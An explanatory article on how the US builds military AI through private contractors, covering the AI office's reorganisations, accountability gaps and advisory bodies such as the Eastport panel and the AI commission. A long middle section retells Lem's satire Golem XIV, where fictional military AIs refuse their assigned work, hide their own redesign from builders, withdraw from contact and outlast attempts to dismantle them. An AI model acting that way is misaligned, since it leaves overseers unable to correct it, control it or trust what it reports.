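# Military AI built by private contractors: advisory bodies, secretaries of defence and accountability

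## What the contractor arrangement is and who takes part in it

Armed forces seldom build their own advanced computer systems. In the contractor model, the state sets the goal and pays private firms to build the system. The United States has often used this model since the 1950s, when it paid firms for SAGE, a computer network that tracked aircraft from radar reports. A current contractor is Palantir Technologies, the software company behind the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for commanding operations and sorting intelligence. Boards of outside experts help officials choose the goals, and a secretary of defence or a deputy decides. Legislators, auditors and judges can examine the result afterwards, sometimes much later.

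The phrase "military intelligence" has two meanings. The older one is information about an enemy, such as where its ships are or what its generals plan. The newer one is machine reasoning for armed forces, whether or not it concerns an enemy, and includes software that predicts when an engine will need repair. American law defines artificial intelligence broadly, as a machine-based system that can, for objectives that people define, make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" (quoted in Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*). The definition doesn't require a particular technique, so on a plain reading SAGE would qualify. Maven fits both meanings of "military intelligence" because it searches satellite and drone imagery for information about an enemy, and a machine does part of the reasoning. The term "military intelligence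 system" covers both kinds and means a machine that reasons, predicts or analyses for armed forces or military spy agencies.

### The department and its AI office

The US defence ministry's legal name is still the Department of Defense. President Donald Trump introduced "Department of War" as a secondary title by executive order in September 2025, but only Congress can change the legal name. A Senate committee backed the change in June 2026, according to Military Times' *Senate committee backs Department of War name change* (2026). The House passed a defence bill containing it on 22 July, according to the Associated Press' *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026). The full Senate had not taken up the bill by mid-November. The bill will expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress does not finish work on it, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

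The department's central AI office began in 2018 as the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), a briefing for legislators. The center sat under the department's chief information officer, and its job was to coordinate AI projects worth more than $15 million a year. In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered its replacement by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), whose head reported directly to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 her successor, Steve Feinberg, moved the CDAO down a level, to report to the under secretary for research and engineering.

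People disagreed about what that last move meant. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought it signalled to the force that AI was not a priority. Supporters said it connected the laboratory to the battlefield. Neither side had measurements to support its view, but there is a partial precedent. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly said that the arrangement "impeded its influence". Congress then required the unit's director to report directly to the secretary.

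In November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. Trump had signed an order on 29 September telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their letters, websites and reports. The order, printed in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, does not change existing contracts or regulations, and its term "super intelligence" covers everything the statute already calls AI. The new name therefore marks no advance in the technology, although researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical machines well beyond human ability. Cameron Stanley, who has run the office since January 2026, kept the post, and the department expected its programmes and dealings with industry to continue unchanged, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

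### From the secretary to the soldier

The secretary of defence, a civilian member of the president's cabinet, decides which programmes the department will pursue and gives them money and authority. In return, the secretary gets something the armed forces can use, but takes the political blame if it fails. The deputy does much of this work, and signed the orders for both moves of the AI office.

Below them is the defence acquisition system, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisition Reform* (2025) describes as the department's process for developing and buying goods and services from contractors. A programme manager runs each project from day to day, turning what the department wants into written requirements, monitoring the supplier's progress and arranging tests. Under the U.S. Code, that manager normally reports directly to a portfolio acquisition executive, a senior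 official with authority over the plans and budgets of a group of programmes. In November 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that these executives would replace the older programme executive offices and promised that each would be the "single accountable official" (Lopez, 2026, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*). The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* lets them move money between efforts and change a system's features along the way. However, the Congressional Research Service noted that some of the proposed laws to move authority down to this level could weaken oversight by the secretary's own staff.

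An advisory body can advise the department but cannot sign or stop a contract. Its members are largely outsiders, often scientists, executives and retired officers. They offer expertise and judgement that does not depend on promotion inside the department. In return, they receive briefings, access to senior people and some influence over where money goes next. The department bears the consequences if their advice turns out badly.

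The prime contractor is the firm that signs the contract with the department. It is paid for the work and usually gains experience that helps it win the next contract. If all goes well, the department gets a working system and one firm that must answer for it. In July 2026, for example, the department gave Accenture Federal Services an $821 million task order for the core integration of its War Data Platform, which includes running the data operations, connecting the tools, cybersecurity and the help desk. Making other companies' products work together is a large part of what primes do. They hire subcontractors for the pieces, and a small firm two or three tiers down may understand a component better than anyone in the Pentagon. But officials normally cannot give a subcontractor orders, because the government's contract is with the prime.

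The last party in the arrangement is the military user, who may be an analyst, a commander or a clerk. Users supply data, describe what they need and make complaints, which may be ignored. They receive the tool but seldom choose who makes it. Some users work for contractors. GenAI.mil, the department's portal for generative AI, is open to all of its military, civilian and contract employees, according to the timeline in the CDAO's *Organization*.

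Some people also work in both government and industry. Stanley ran Project Maven, the programme behind the Maven Smart System, then worked on national security at Amazon Web Services before returning to lead the CDAO. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four Silicon Valley executives as lieutenant colonels in the Reserve, and at least two of them held, or had recently held, full-time jobs at OpenAI, according to Task & Purpose's *The Pentagon is throwing $200 million at 'Grok for Government'*. The department needs people who know both sides, but these overlapping roles make it harder to tell whose interest a recommendation serves.

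Overseers stand outside the line. Congress provides money and legal authority, and it receives testimony and reports. Its control of funding can hold up new programmes. In the autumn of 2026 the department was operating under a stopgap law that kept funding at the previous year's level until 11 December, and Greenberg Traurig pointed out that programmes due to begin in the new budget year generally could not start. The Government Accountability Office audits programmes for Congress, and the department has its own inspector general. Courts act only when someone brings a case, such as a losing bidder or a supplier that the government has punished. Their rulings bind the department but rest largely on the facts the parties present.

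### Other ways to get a system built

A state has at least three alternatives to the contractor model. They differ in who does the work, who owns the means of doing it and who pays for development.

The state can use a government laboratory. The Naval Research Laboratory, whose scientists are federal employees, built GRAB, a satellite that collected Soviet radar signals from 1960. In this arrangement, the same government orders the work, employs the people who do it and owns whatever they learn.

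A government can also own a plant and hire a firm to run it. During the Second World War, Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak, ran the US government's Y-12 uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Under this arrangement the government gets the company's managers and engineers but still owns the buildings and machines, so in principle it can change the operator.

The department can also buy a finished commercial product, as it does when it licenses office software from Microsoft. The firm has already paid for development and chosen the design, and the department is one of many customers. The department gets a product that others have tried, quickly and at a known price, but has little say in its design.

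Today's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, combine this last method with the contractor model. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI trained their models chiefly for a commercial market. The department then pays to adapt them to its work, as it did with awards of up to $200 million to each firm in July 2025. The CDAO's *Organization* describes the office's mission as harnessing "advanced private sector AI" and adapting it. The state therefore sets the goal of the adaptation, but the firm has already decided what went into the model, how it behaves and often what customers may do with it. Stanley's description of the renamed office's mission as harnessing "sovereign Super Intelligence" fits poorly with the firm's control over these decisions.

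The department has also been trying to own more of its computing infrastructure. According to DefenseScoop, it asked for $29.5 billion for fiscal year 2027 to build an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers and secure data centres. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* gives a larger figure, $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, in a request that would go through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass spending by simple majority. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reports that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, conceded in December 2026 that a large defence reconciliation bill was probably a dead end. Even with the money, the department would own the computers and buildings, as the government does at Oak Ridge, but would still license any company models it ran there.

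### The principal–agent problem

If you hire a builder to repair your roof while you are abroad, the builder can see whether the timber is rotten and you cannot. The builder also earns more if you agree to replace it. This is an example of the principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone to act in your interest when you cannot fully see what they do. You are the principal and the builder is the agent. The problem requires a difference in both interests and knowledge, so you could worry less if the builder were going to live in the house and shared your interest in a sound roof.

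Military AI involves a chain of such relationships. Congress relies on the secretary, the secretary on a programme office, the office on a prime contractor and the prime on its subcontractors. At each step the party who pays knows less about the work than the party who does it. AI widens this gap because a supplier knows what data it trained a model on and which tests went badly, while a programme office may see only the model's answers to the cases the office thought to try. Even the supplier's engineers often cannot explain why a large model gave a particular answer.

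The usual remedies all have drawbacks. The department can buy a prototype before it commits to more, though a system that does well in a trial may do worse in service. It can keep two suppliers competing, but then it pays for much of the work twice. It can hire inspectors who understand the technology, if it can match what the firms would pay them. It can threaten to change suppliers, but this stops working once vendor lock-in makes a replacement too expensive or too slow. Using a government laboratory reduces the conflict over profit, but a laboratory director also has a budget to defend and knows more about the work than the minister does.

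A firm that wants to limit how customers use its model may also be unable to see what the armed forces do with it on secret networks. In July 2025, Task & Purpose asked the Pentagon whether the new AI contracts would include control of live weapons. An official replied that the work would span "warfighting, intelligence, business, and enterprise information systems", which left the question open.

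### What accountability requires

Accountability is the ability to find out what someone did, judge it, and impose a consequence. Finding out requires records and names, judging requires a standard, and imposing a consequence requires some power over the person or firm. Few of the actors in the chain can do all three. Auditors at the Government Accountability Office are good at finding out and judging, but they cannot cancel a contract. Congress can cut off funding but depends on others to tell it what happened. A programme office can formally do all three, but it may also have made the mistake in question.

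The renamed AI office has already had trouble with the first ability. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that in November 2026 Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was directing the Maven Smart System programme. An anonymous source told her that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer held the post. The office's new website listed only Stanley and his principal deputy, while earlier versions had listed more people. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI company, told her that who runs such a programme "isn't a minor detail". This refusal to answer a reporter does not prove that nobody is in charge, and Congress has other ways of asking. But a soldier or supplier with a complaint about Maven could not learn from the website whom to contact.

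Judging whether an award has succeeded requires a clear goal, and public statements do not always give one. When the CDAO announced the 2025 awards, it described their purposes in phrases such as "critical national security challenges" and "DoD use cases", and did not explain them. The agreements themselves may be more exact, but an outsider who had only the announcement could not have said what would count as failure.

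The most obvious consequence a firm faces is losing its contract, and the president has now made that a penalty for something other than bad work. On 20 November 2026 Trump ordered federal contractors and subcontractors, tens of thousands of businesses, to consult the White House before answering questions from Congress and to withhold communications that the White House considers privileged. Firms that disobey risk losing their contracts and future federal work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026). The White House presented the order as a defence of executive privilege, the president's power to keep White House deliberations confidential, and accused some congressional leaders of intruding on it by harassing contractors. Courts may have to settle how far that privilege reaches. The order came shortly before Democrats take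 over the congressional committees in January 2027. Adam Smith, who is in line to lead the House Armed Services Committee, has said he plans to examine contracts with private companies, among other things. A supplier that answers his questions without consulting the White House, or that gives him communications the White House considers privileged, could lose its government business.

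## Stanisław Lem's fictional account of the whole arrangement

In *Imaginary Magnitude*, a collection of introductions to books that mostly do not exist, the Polish writer Stanisław Lem tells the history of a military AI programme from its first budget to the courtroom. The story fills most of the foreword to "Golem XIV", the supposed lectures of a supercomputer that the Pentagon paid for and could not use. According to *Potwór z Massachusetts* ("The Monster of Massachusetts"), by the literary historian Stanisław Bereś (2015), the foreword and first lecture came out in Polish in 1973 and the full book in 1981. The narrator, Irving T. Creve, is an invented scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who writes in the dry tone of an official historian.

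The story is satire, and Lem made up the board, the money and the machines, so it is not evidence of how any real programme behaved. But it follows advisers, a secretary of defence, private firms, testers, legislators and prosecutors through one project for about forty years, and real programmes seldom leave a public record that complete. This makes it a convenient way to see how the parts of such a programme might work or fail together.

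### The board and its contractors

By the 1980s in Creve's history, military computers already pick targets for nuclear attack and process satellite observations. General Stewart Eagleton proposes the "Sole-Strategist Idea", a single powerful centre that would use economic, military, political and social data to keep improving America's position in the world in every phase short of war. Congress passes the necessary laws despite objections from liberals, pacifists and many scientists, including specialists in thinking machines.

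In Lem's account, the government creates the United States Intellectronical Board (USIB) in 1986. ("Intellectronics" is his word for the engineering of thinking machines.) The board answers to the president and has its own budget, $19 billion in the first year. It hires several big firms, including IBM, Nortronics and Cybermatics, to build a prototype, with Secretary of Defense Leonard Davenport in the chair and help from an advisory body "semiofficially delegated by the Pentagon". The prototype's code name is HANN, short for Hannibal, but because of the press and some leaks, most people call it ULVIC, for "Ultimative Victor".

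This set-up has a weakness before anyone has built anything. The board is formally outside the Pentagon because it answers to the president, but the secretary of defence chairs it and the Pentagon supplies the advisers, so nobody in the group has much reason to ask whether the armed forces need the machine. The word "semiofficially" also leaves it unclear whom the advisers speak for and who would answer for bad advice. Creve does not name any of the advisers.

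The firms deliver prototypes, including GILGAMESH, which runs on light instead of electricity and works a million times faster than ENIAC, the American computer of the 1940s. Engineers construct every generation of machine until just after 2000, when a national computer network starts breeding new designs by a kind of simulated evolution. The network does this at night, when few people are using it, and gets through sixty-five generations in about a decade. Only the designs that seem worth the trouble are physically built.

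Breeding the machine changes the principal–agent problem, because the contractor may now know hardly more about it than the Pentagon does. No engineer chose how the machine thinks, so an inspector could read every document in the factory without finding out.

### Built-in obedience and Professor Patch's warning

Some of the bred machines dither over decisions, a condition people on the project call machine neurosis. Lem explains it by comparing an insect with a man. An insect is born with its instincts complete and cannot question them. Computers up to the twentieth generation were like that. A man has to learn how to behave, so he can also revise what he has learned. An eightieth-generation computer needs something close to a child's upbringing, so it can also think about the rules it learns.

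The designers build certain commands into the machine's structure instead of teaching it a moral code. It must serve the national interest, uphold the principles of the Constitution and conform to the decisions of the president. These commands are meant to work as natural drives do in people. A man can change his whole outlook on life, but he cannot get rid of the sexual urge by deciding to. Similarly, the machine may think whatever it likes, but its goals are supposed to remain the ones its makers gave it.

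Eldon Patch, a professor of psychonics (the story's science of machine minds), tells a congress of his colleagues that this may not hold. A computer may cross what he calls the "axiological threshold" (axiology is the study of values) and begin to question every principle its makers instilled. If it cannot oppose a command directly, it can find a way around it. The designers' own comparison with the sexual urge supports his argument. Nobody can switch off that urge, but some people take vows of celibacy, and many more use contraception, which defeats the urge's biological purpose without removing it.

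Creve records no answer to this argument from the board. The people who control its policy dislike the psychonics specialists, whom they consider left-wing liberals. Official statements ridicule Patch, as does the White House spokesman, and a campaign to discredit him lumps his paper together with the irrational fears of the day. A sociologist, E. Lickey, also warns about the strategist in a best seller called *Cybernetics—Death Chamber of Civilization*, which predicts that it will subjugate humanity, perhaps in a secret pact with a Russian computer. Lickey's lurid forecast reaches far more readers than Patch's careful one, and presumably makes both easier to dismiss.

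In 2019 an institute in Illinois builds ETHOR BIS to a government order. It is a prototype computer of "unimpeachable morals" for studying machine behaviour. Its values are completely stable, and it withstands "tests of subversive derailment". A year later the first Golem goes into service with the White House's advisers, and nobody demonstrates against it. Golem stands for "General Operator, Long-range, Ethically Stabilized, Multimodeling", which includes the claim of ethical stability that Patch disputed.

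These tests were poor evidence about what Patch feared, though Creve doesn't report that anyone rigged them. The institute built ETHOR BIS specially for research on morals, and its results need not carry over to a bigger machine with a different job. Judging by their name, the tests also checked whether somebody could subvert the machine, while Patch was worried about what it might conclude by itself. Golem VI's trial has a similar limitation. In 2020 it commands the Atlantic Pact's manoeuvres and beats a staff of the finest West Point graduates. That is good evidence that it can win a war game, but no evidence that a more intelligent successor will be willing to take part in one.

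### A rival without evidence, and a refusal

Even after this victory, the Pentagon remembers the Soviet lead in rockets and space travel, and does not intend to wait for the Soviet Union to build a better strategist. There are no reports of any such work, which the CIA and the Pentagon take as a sign that the Russians are working in the utmost secrecy. When Soviet scientists say at international conferences that their country is building no such machines, the Americans treat the denial as a smokescreen. Because they take both silence and denial as confirmation, it is hard to think of any news from Moscow that could have stopped the race.

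Lem took the real arms race seriously. In *Twenty-Two Answers and Two Postscripts*, a written interview with Csicsery-Ronay (1986), he said that when neither side trusts the other to keep agreements, each does its utmost to avoid being overtaken. He was referring to the Cold War and to his later novel *Fiasco*, both of which involve two sides. In the Golem story, only one side appears to be racing.

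The search for an ultimate strategist costs $119 billion over three years. The Army and Navy spend another $46 billion preparing for the new style of command, mostly on housing the machine under the Rocky Mountains, where builders cover parts of the rock in armour plate four metres thick, shaped to look like mountainside. Opposition grows in Congress, but "backstage political maneuvers" get the board's orders through. Later there are tens of billions more in spending and another six giant machines.

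The trouble starts in 2023, when Golem XII, serving as chief of the general staff during a crisis over Patagonia, assesses General T. Oliver's intelligence and refuses to work with him. At the inquiry it gravely insults three members of a special Senate commission. Officials hush the matter up, and after several more clashes they have the machine dismantled. The factory rejects Golem XIII as schizophrenic. Golem XIV takes nearly two years to set up, and balks the first time it takes part in drawing up the annual plans for nuclear attack. It then tells a group of officers and experts that it has no interest in the Pentagon's doctrine or in America's position in the world. It does not change its mind when they threaten to dismantle it.

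The board's last hope is Honest Annie, a machine of a new type ("Annie" is short for "annihilator"). After nine months of the normal education, it cuts itself off from the outside world and stops answering questions. Officials suspect the builders of sabotage and are arranging an FBI inquiry when somebody leaks the secret to the press. In the scandal that follows, an unknown person in the Pentagon sends a detachment to dismantle both machines, but the armed guards refuse to let the detachment do so.

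Both houses of Congress appoint commissions, which investigate for two years. They discover another machine, SUPERMASTER, still in the factory, which Cybermatics had built for the Army in top secrecy. Under questioning, SUPERMASTER recommends universal disarmament, and a general tries to assault it. The attorney general wants to indict the six members of the board's executive committee and the experts who designed the project. The case fails because evidence in court shows that nobody had acted against the United States and that the machines' behaviour resulted inevitably from how artificial intelligence evolves. The country has spent $276 billion on what Creve calls "a set of luminal philosophers", luminal because they run on light.

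### Who knew, who could judge and who paid

Accountability requires that people learn what happened. In the story, everyone close to Golem XII knows early on about the incident of 2023, as do at least three members of the Senate commission, but at first nobody outside Congress and the project is told. Creve attributes the delay to the project's normal secrecy, though the people the computer insulted may also have wanted to avoid publicity. SUPERMASTER is a worse case, since the investigators learn of it only during their inquiry into the project.

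Lem adds a second preface in the voice of an anonymous spokesman for the Pentagon and the board, who complains that Golem gradually became its own builder and told no one. Golem admitted to a congressional committee, "I informed no one", and compared itself to Daedalus, who did not tell King Minos about certain properties of feathers and wax. Because the contractors did not know this, even a full and honest report from them would have left out the most important fact. The public learns what has happened from a leak, when the machines already exist and most of the money has been spent.

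Patch and his colleagues were the people best able to judge the project, but the board ignored them because of their supposed politics. The board had the authority to judge it but would have been assessing its own work. Congress could have cut off the money, and a growing number of members wanted to, but they were defeated by deals behind the scenes. The court, the first independent judge of the affair, considered whether the defendants had been disloyal, which they had not. Creve mentions no charge of negligence, even though a specialist had described the failure in advance and officials had responded with a smear campaign. If the machines' rebellion was inevitable, as the court heard, that clears the board of sabotage but makes its treatment of Patch look worse.

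Taxpayers paid, and the Pentagon's spokesman concedes that nobody had asked for their consent. A number of promising politicians lost their careers. Patch was right, and his reputation was attacked for it long before any board member risked prosecution. The firms seem to have got off fairly lightly. Creve mentions that their financial disputes with the government helped to get several prototypes dismantled or damaged, but he does not report that any firm lost later work over the affair. Davenport, the secretary of defence, does not appear again after the sentence about the contracts. The scandal came nearly forty years after the board was founded, so few penalties could have reached the people who signed the first orders.

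The Pentagon lends Golem XIV and Honest Annie to MIT in perpetuity, but the spending does not quite stop. In the afterword, Creve's colleague Richard Popp remembers how quickly the money came through when Golem wanted a new roof to shield it from cosmic radiation. He suspects the Pentagon still secretly hoped to get some use out of the machines.

### How seriously to take it

In a comment on his official website, Lem.pl, Lem says that readers should take the story of Golem's parting from humanity "with tongue in cheek". But many of Golem's opinions, especially on the accidental origin of man, were Lem's own in a more emphatic form, and he compared the book to a projector that enlarges its images. He told Csicsery-Ronay that he put some faith in Golem's ideas, because one could extrapolate them from real successes in computer science, but that readers should take the vision as a whole with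 a grain of salt.

None of these remarks concern boards or contracts. In *Apocryphs*, a short introduction to his invented reviews and lectures, Lem describes such imitations as the stairs he had to climb before he could make Golem speak. The history of the USIB is probably part of that preparation, and it would be a mistake to treat it as his considered theory of how the Pentagon buys things.

Bereś similarly reads it as a pretext for the lectures. He finds the rebellion unusual because it harms nobody and the government loses, at most, several hundred billion dollars and its electronic strategist. This slightly understates the harm, since Bereś himself credits the machines with a string of apparent accidents that stops a group of terrorists, and in the afterword four of the group die. The philosopher Mariusz Wojewoda (2025), in *Projekt Golem XXV*, concludes that people should worry more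 about other people using AI against them. Golem has no interest in power, unlike the machines in some later scenarios of state AI projects.

Bereś is more convincing on why the public in the story hates the machines. The machines look like traitors because they fail to do what their buyers expected, and he asks how we would treat a washing machine that recited the hymns of the Rigveda instead of washing. The comparison leaves out that the USIB, unlike anyone buying a washing machine, had ordered something that could think. It asked for a strategist with more than 1,900 times a human being's capacity for information, and by all accounts in the story the contractors built one.

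## How advisory bodies shape military AI programmes

Unlike Lem's fictional Pentagon advisers, real American advisers are usually named and have a clear remit, because a 1972 law sets terms for the outside committees that advise the executive branch. They influence programmes early, while officials are still deciding what to ask for and whether anyone could build it.

### From a charter to a budget line

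The secretary of defence approves appointments to the department's own boards and can dismiss their members. Lloyd Austin dismissed the members of dozens of boards in February 2021, soon after he became secretary, and Hegseth did the same with several boards in April 2025. Congress can make a body less dependent on the secretary by letting other officials appoint members. In 2018 it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise the president and Congress. Leaders of congressional committees chose twelve of its fifteen members, and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the other three.

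A committee under the 1972 law cannot meet until it has a charter stating its objectives, the official it reports to, its expected costs and how often it will meet. The charter normally lapses after two years unless the department renews it. For a single study, the official who wants the advice also writes the panel's instructions, and the wording can rule out some answers. In 1985 the office in charge of missile defence asked a panel "to devise an appropriate computational/communication response" to a software problem, according to the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). Members with those instructions can easily report that the problem is hard, but they have to reject the assignment to report that no appropriate response exists.

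Members of an advisory body hear briefings, largely from officials and contractors, who have most of the facts. They debate, draft and submit recommendations, and someone with authority decides whether to act on them.

Advisory bodies get the quickest results when a secretary of defence adopts their advice in a memorandum. In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of technology executives, scientists and former officials, proposed that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Secretary Mark Esper adopted the five principles, with changes to the wording, in February 2020. Advice can also change whom an office reports to. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence urged that the head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center report to the department's top leadership, and Congress put the center under the deputy secretary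 in the defence act that became law in January 2021.

Advice on budgets is harder to put into effect because Congress has to agree to it. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board argued that separate budgets for developing, buying and maintaining a system make little sense for software, which engineers keep rewriting. Congress let the Department of Defense try a single budget category for a handful of software programmes from fiscal year 2021. But Congress had ordered the board's study, so it was already looking for changes. Advisers' influence is generally hard to judge because officials tend to adopt advice they were already inclined to take.

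### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires

Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained the main rules of the 1972 Federal Advisory Committee Act in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). An advisory committee must announce its meetings in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and let the public attend. It must also make the papers it writes or receives available without waiting for a request, whereas the Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to release most records only when someone asks. But officials can close a meeting to discuss classified matters, and they can withhold the same kinds of records that they could withhold under the Freedom of Information Act.

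The act also requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work the committee has to do. It does not specify which points of view count, and some judges have doubted that a court could enforce the rule. On a military AI panel, balance could mean appointing a critic of autonomous weapons or someone from a second cloud-computing company.

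The act defines an advisory committee broadly, as nearly any group that a statute, the president or an agency sets up to obtain advice. The main exception is a group made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. The act also excludes committees that advise the CIA or the director of national intelligence, and Congress can exempt any other body by statute. The law that created the AI commission exempted a similar commission on cyberspace, and a law the next year exempted the advisory board of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites. Under government-wide regulations, a subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee usually doesn't have to hold open meetings, so a board can comply with the act and still hold most of its discussions in private.

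### David Parnas and the Eastport Group

President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, begun in the 1980s and known as "Star Wars", was meant to stop Soviet nuclear missiles in flight, partly with weapons in orbit. It needed software to track missiles, warheads and decoys and assign weapons to them. The software would have little time, because a missile's engines burn for a few minutes, its warheads then coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes, and the final chance to hit them may last 40 seconds.

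David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, joined the panel on this software in May 1985 and resigned in June. He had a security clearance and had consulted for the Naval Research Laboratory since 1972. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*, he spent two weeks writing papers on the problems the panel was supposed to solve and decided that it wouldn't solve them. His main objection was that nobody could test the program properly unless the United States was under attack.

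Plenty of equipment goes to war without a perfect test, but incomplete testing is a bigger problem for software. If a bridge holds ten tonnes and then twenty, an engineer can be fairly sure that it will hold fifteen, because a small change in the load makes a small change in the strain. In software, one different digit can send a program down a path that nobody has ever run. A program with just fifty independent yes-or-no conditions has more than a thousand trillion possible combinations, so testers can try only a tiny share. In practice, large programs become reliable because people use them, find the faults and get them repaired. A missile defence would get no such period of use, and its first real use would be against an enemy who had tried hard to do something unexpected.

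In December 1985 Parnas told a congressional committee that the software for the "Star Wars" plan would be vulnerable to catastrophic failure (Gordon 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*). His argument proves that nobody would have good grounds for relying on the software, but not that it would fail. Parnas also predicted without qualification that the research would fail and that nobody would build the system, which his argument cannot support.

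In *Computing for SDI*, a July 1985 draft preserved by SAILDART, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, objected that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. Verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. McCarthy was right that no such law exists, but a proof doesn't show that the specification itself is right, and the people writing the one for SDI would have had to guess how the Soviet Union would attack.

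The rest of the panel, now called the Eastport Study Group, met for 17 days that summer and reported in December. They agreed with Parnas that any program of that size would contain errors and that a full-scale test would be impossible short of war. But they concluded that the software could be built with technology "that could be developed within the next several years", provided that the designers chose the right overall structure for the system.

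The group reasoned from America's own nuclear missiles, which nobody had tested in a full-scale war either. If one type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 trials, planners can estimate how a whole fleet would do, because one missile's breakdown does not generally cause another's. The group wanted a defence with the same property. Satellites would work in small, loosely connected groups, relying mostly on local information, so that a trial of a few would give evidence about them all. The drawback would be some wasted effort, such as two weapons firing at the same warhead. The group estimated that tight coordination would gain only about 20 percent in such cases, and thought that this was worth giving up for a system that people could test.

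This is a serious answer to Parnas, but it depends on failures being independent. Worn valves in two missiles fail separately, but satellites running copies of the same program share its mistakes, so one unfamiliar kind of attack could set off the same mistake in all of them at once. The group recommended extensive redundancy and cross-checking, but those measures help most when the copies differ, which means paying for some of the programming more than once.

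The Eastport Study Group criticised the contractors much more harshly than the programme. Ten firms or teams had produced outline designs that year. Those who presented to the group had planned the sensors and weapons first and paid only "lip service" to the software, treating it as less than five percent of the cost. The group thought such designs would probably fail because they needed excessively sophisticated software. In February 1986 the programme office circulated the report with a covering memorandum. In it, the office quoted both the encouraging conclusion and the warning that software was the programme's paramount problem, and said the findings agreed with its own assessment.

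### What the panel members stood to gain

The programme office offered its advisers $1,000 a day, so a member paid for all 17 meeting days would have earned $17,000. Parnas was more worried about research money. In the interview *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, Parnas (1987) recalled scientists who knew that the defence Reagan had described wasn't real but told him "it is good for my laboratory". Old friends had written to him that any way of getting more money for their research was legitimate.

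This is one man's account of what unnamed people told him, and it does not show that any panel member distorted a judgement. The final list has eight members: four university researchers, two scientific officers from the Office of Naval Research and two people from companies. They recommended that the programme office keep a permanent panel of scientific advisers, hire leading researchers to do technical work for its managers, and include university groups in checking its simulations. These were sensible ideas for an office that was short of computer scientists. Unlike a recommendation to stop the programme, they would also have created work for people like the panel's members.

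Two of the members, Cohen and Seitz (1986), replied to Parnas and another critic, Herbert Lin, in *Star Wars Software*, published in *Science*. They accused each critic of pursuing "his own crusade" and noted that the group had covered only technical and management questions. "It was not our charter to propose national policy," they wrote. That is a fair reply to anyone who wanted the group to settle the arms race, but a weaker one to Parnas, because whether a program can be trusted is a technical question.

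Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment study the same question. *SDI* (1988), the office's report, found a "significant probability" that the software would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. Catastrophic failure meant a loss of at least 90 percent of the system's performance. Parnas and Charles Seitz, a leading member of the Eastport Group, sat on the office's advisory panel alongside executives from defence firms, and the programme's chief scientist attended as an observer. Programme officials replied that the software problems were manageable, and that the United States had deployed Minuteman missiles and the Aegis ship defence without complete tests.

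Nobody built the full defence, so no result shows which side was right. The comparison is still useful because Seitz and Parnas advised on both studies, though Parnas only briefly. The Office of Technology Assessment did not need the programme to continue, and Congress had asked it whether the software was feasible, not how to make it feasible. It also had two more years of evidence, which may explain part of the difference.

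### The innovation board, the AI commission and a lawsuit

Defense Secretary Ash Carter set up the Defense Innovation Board in 2016 to bring Silicon Valley's practices into the department. Its first chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who was then executive chairman of its parent company, Alphabet. He later chaired the AI commission, whose other members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In December 2022 those four companies won places on the Pentagon's main cloud-computing contract, worth up to $9 billion.

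The companies may have won the cloud contracts without the commission's help. They were the obvious bidders, and the department had been trying to buy cloud computing since before the commission existed. But their executives had helped to write the advice on how much AI the government needed. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission called for federal spending on non-military AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It also wanted the armed forces to be ready to use AI widely by 2025, and it opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. This may have been good advice, and a panel without technology executives might have agreed on it, but one would also expect it from people whose companies sold AI.

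At first, outsiders could not follow how the commission reached its views. According to Inside Defense, it first met on 11 March 2019 to hear from the Defense Department, the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and members of Congress. By September it had received more than a hundred briefings but had published no agendas or minutes. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group that campaigns for privacy and open government, wrote to request its records and notice of its meetings. The commission acknowledged the letter but gave no further answer, and EPIC sued two weeks later. EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019) lists the Defense Department and the commission's senior officers among the defendants.

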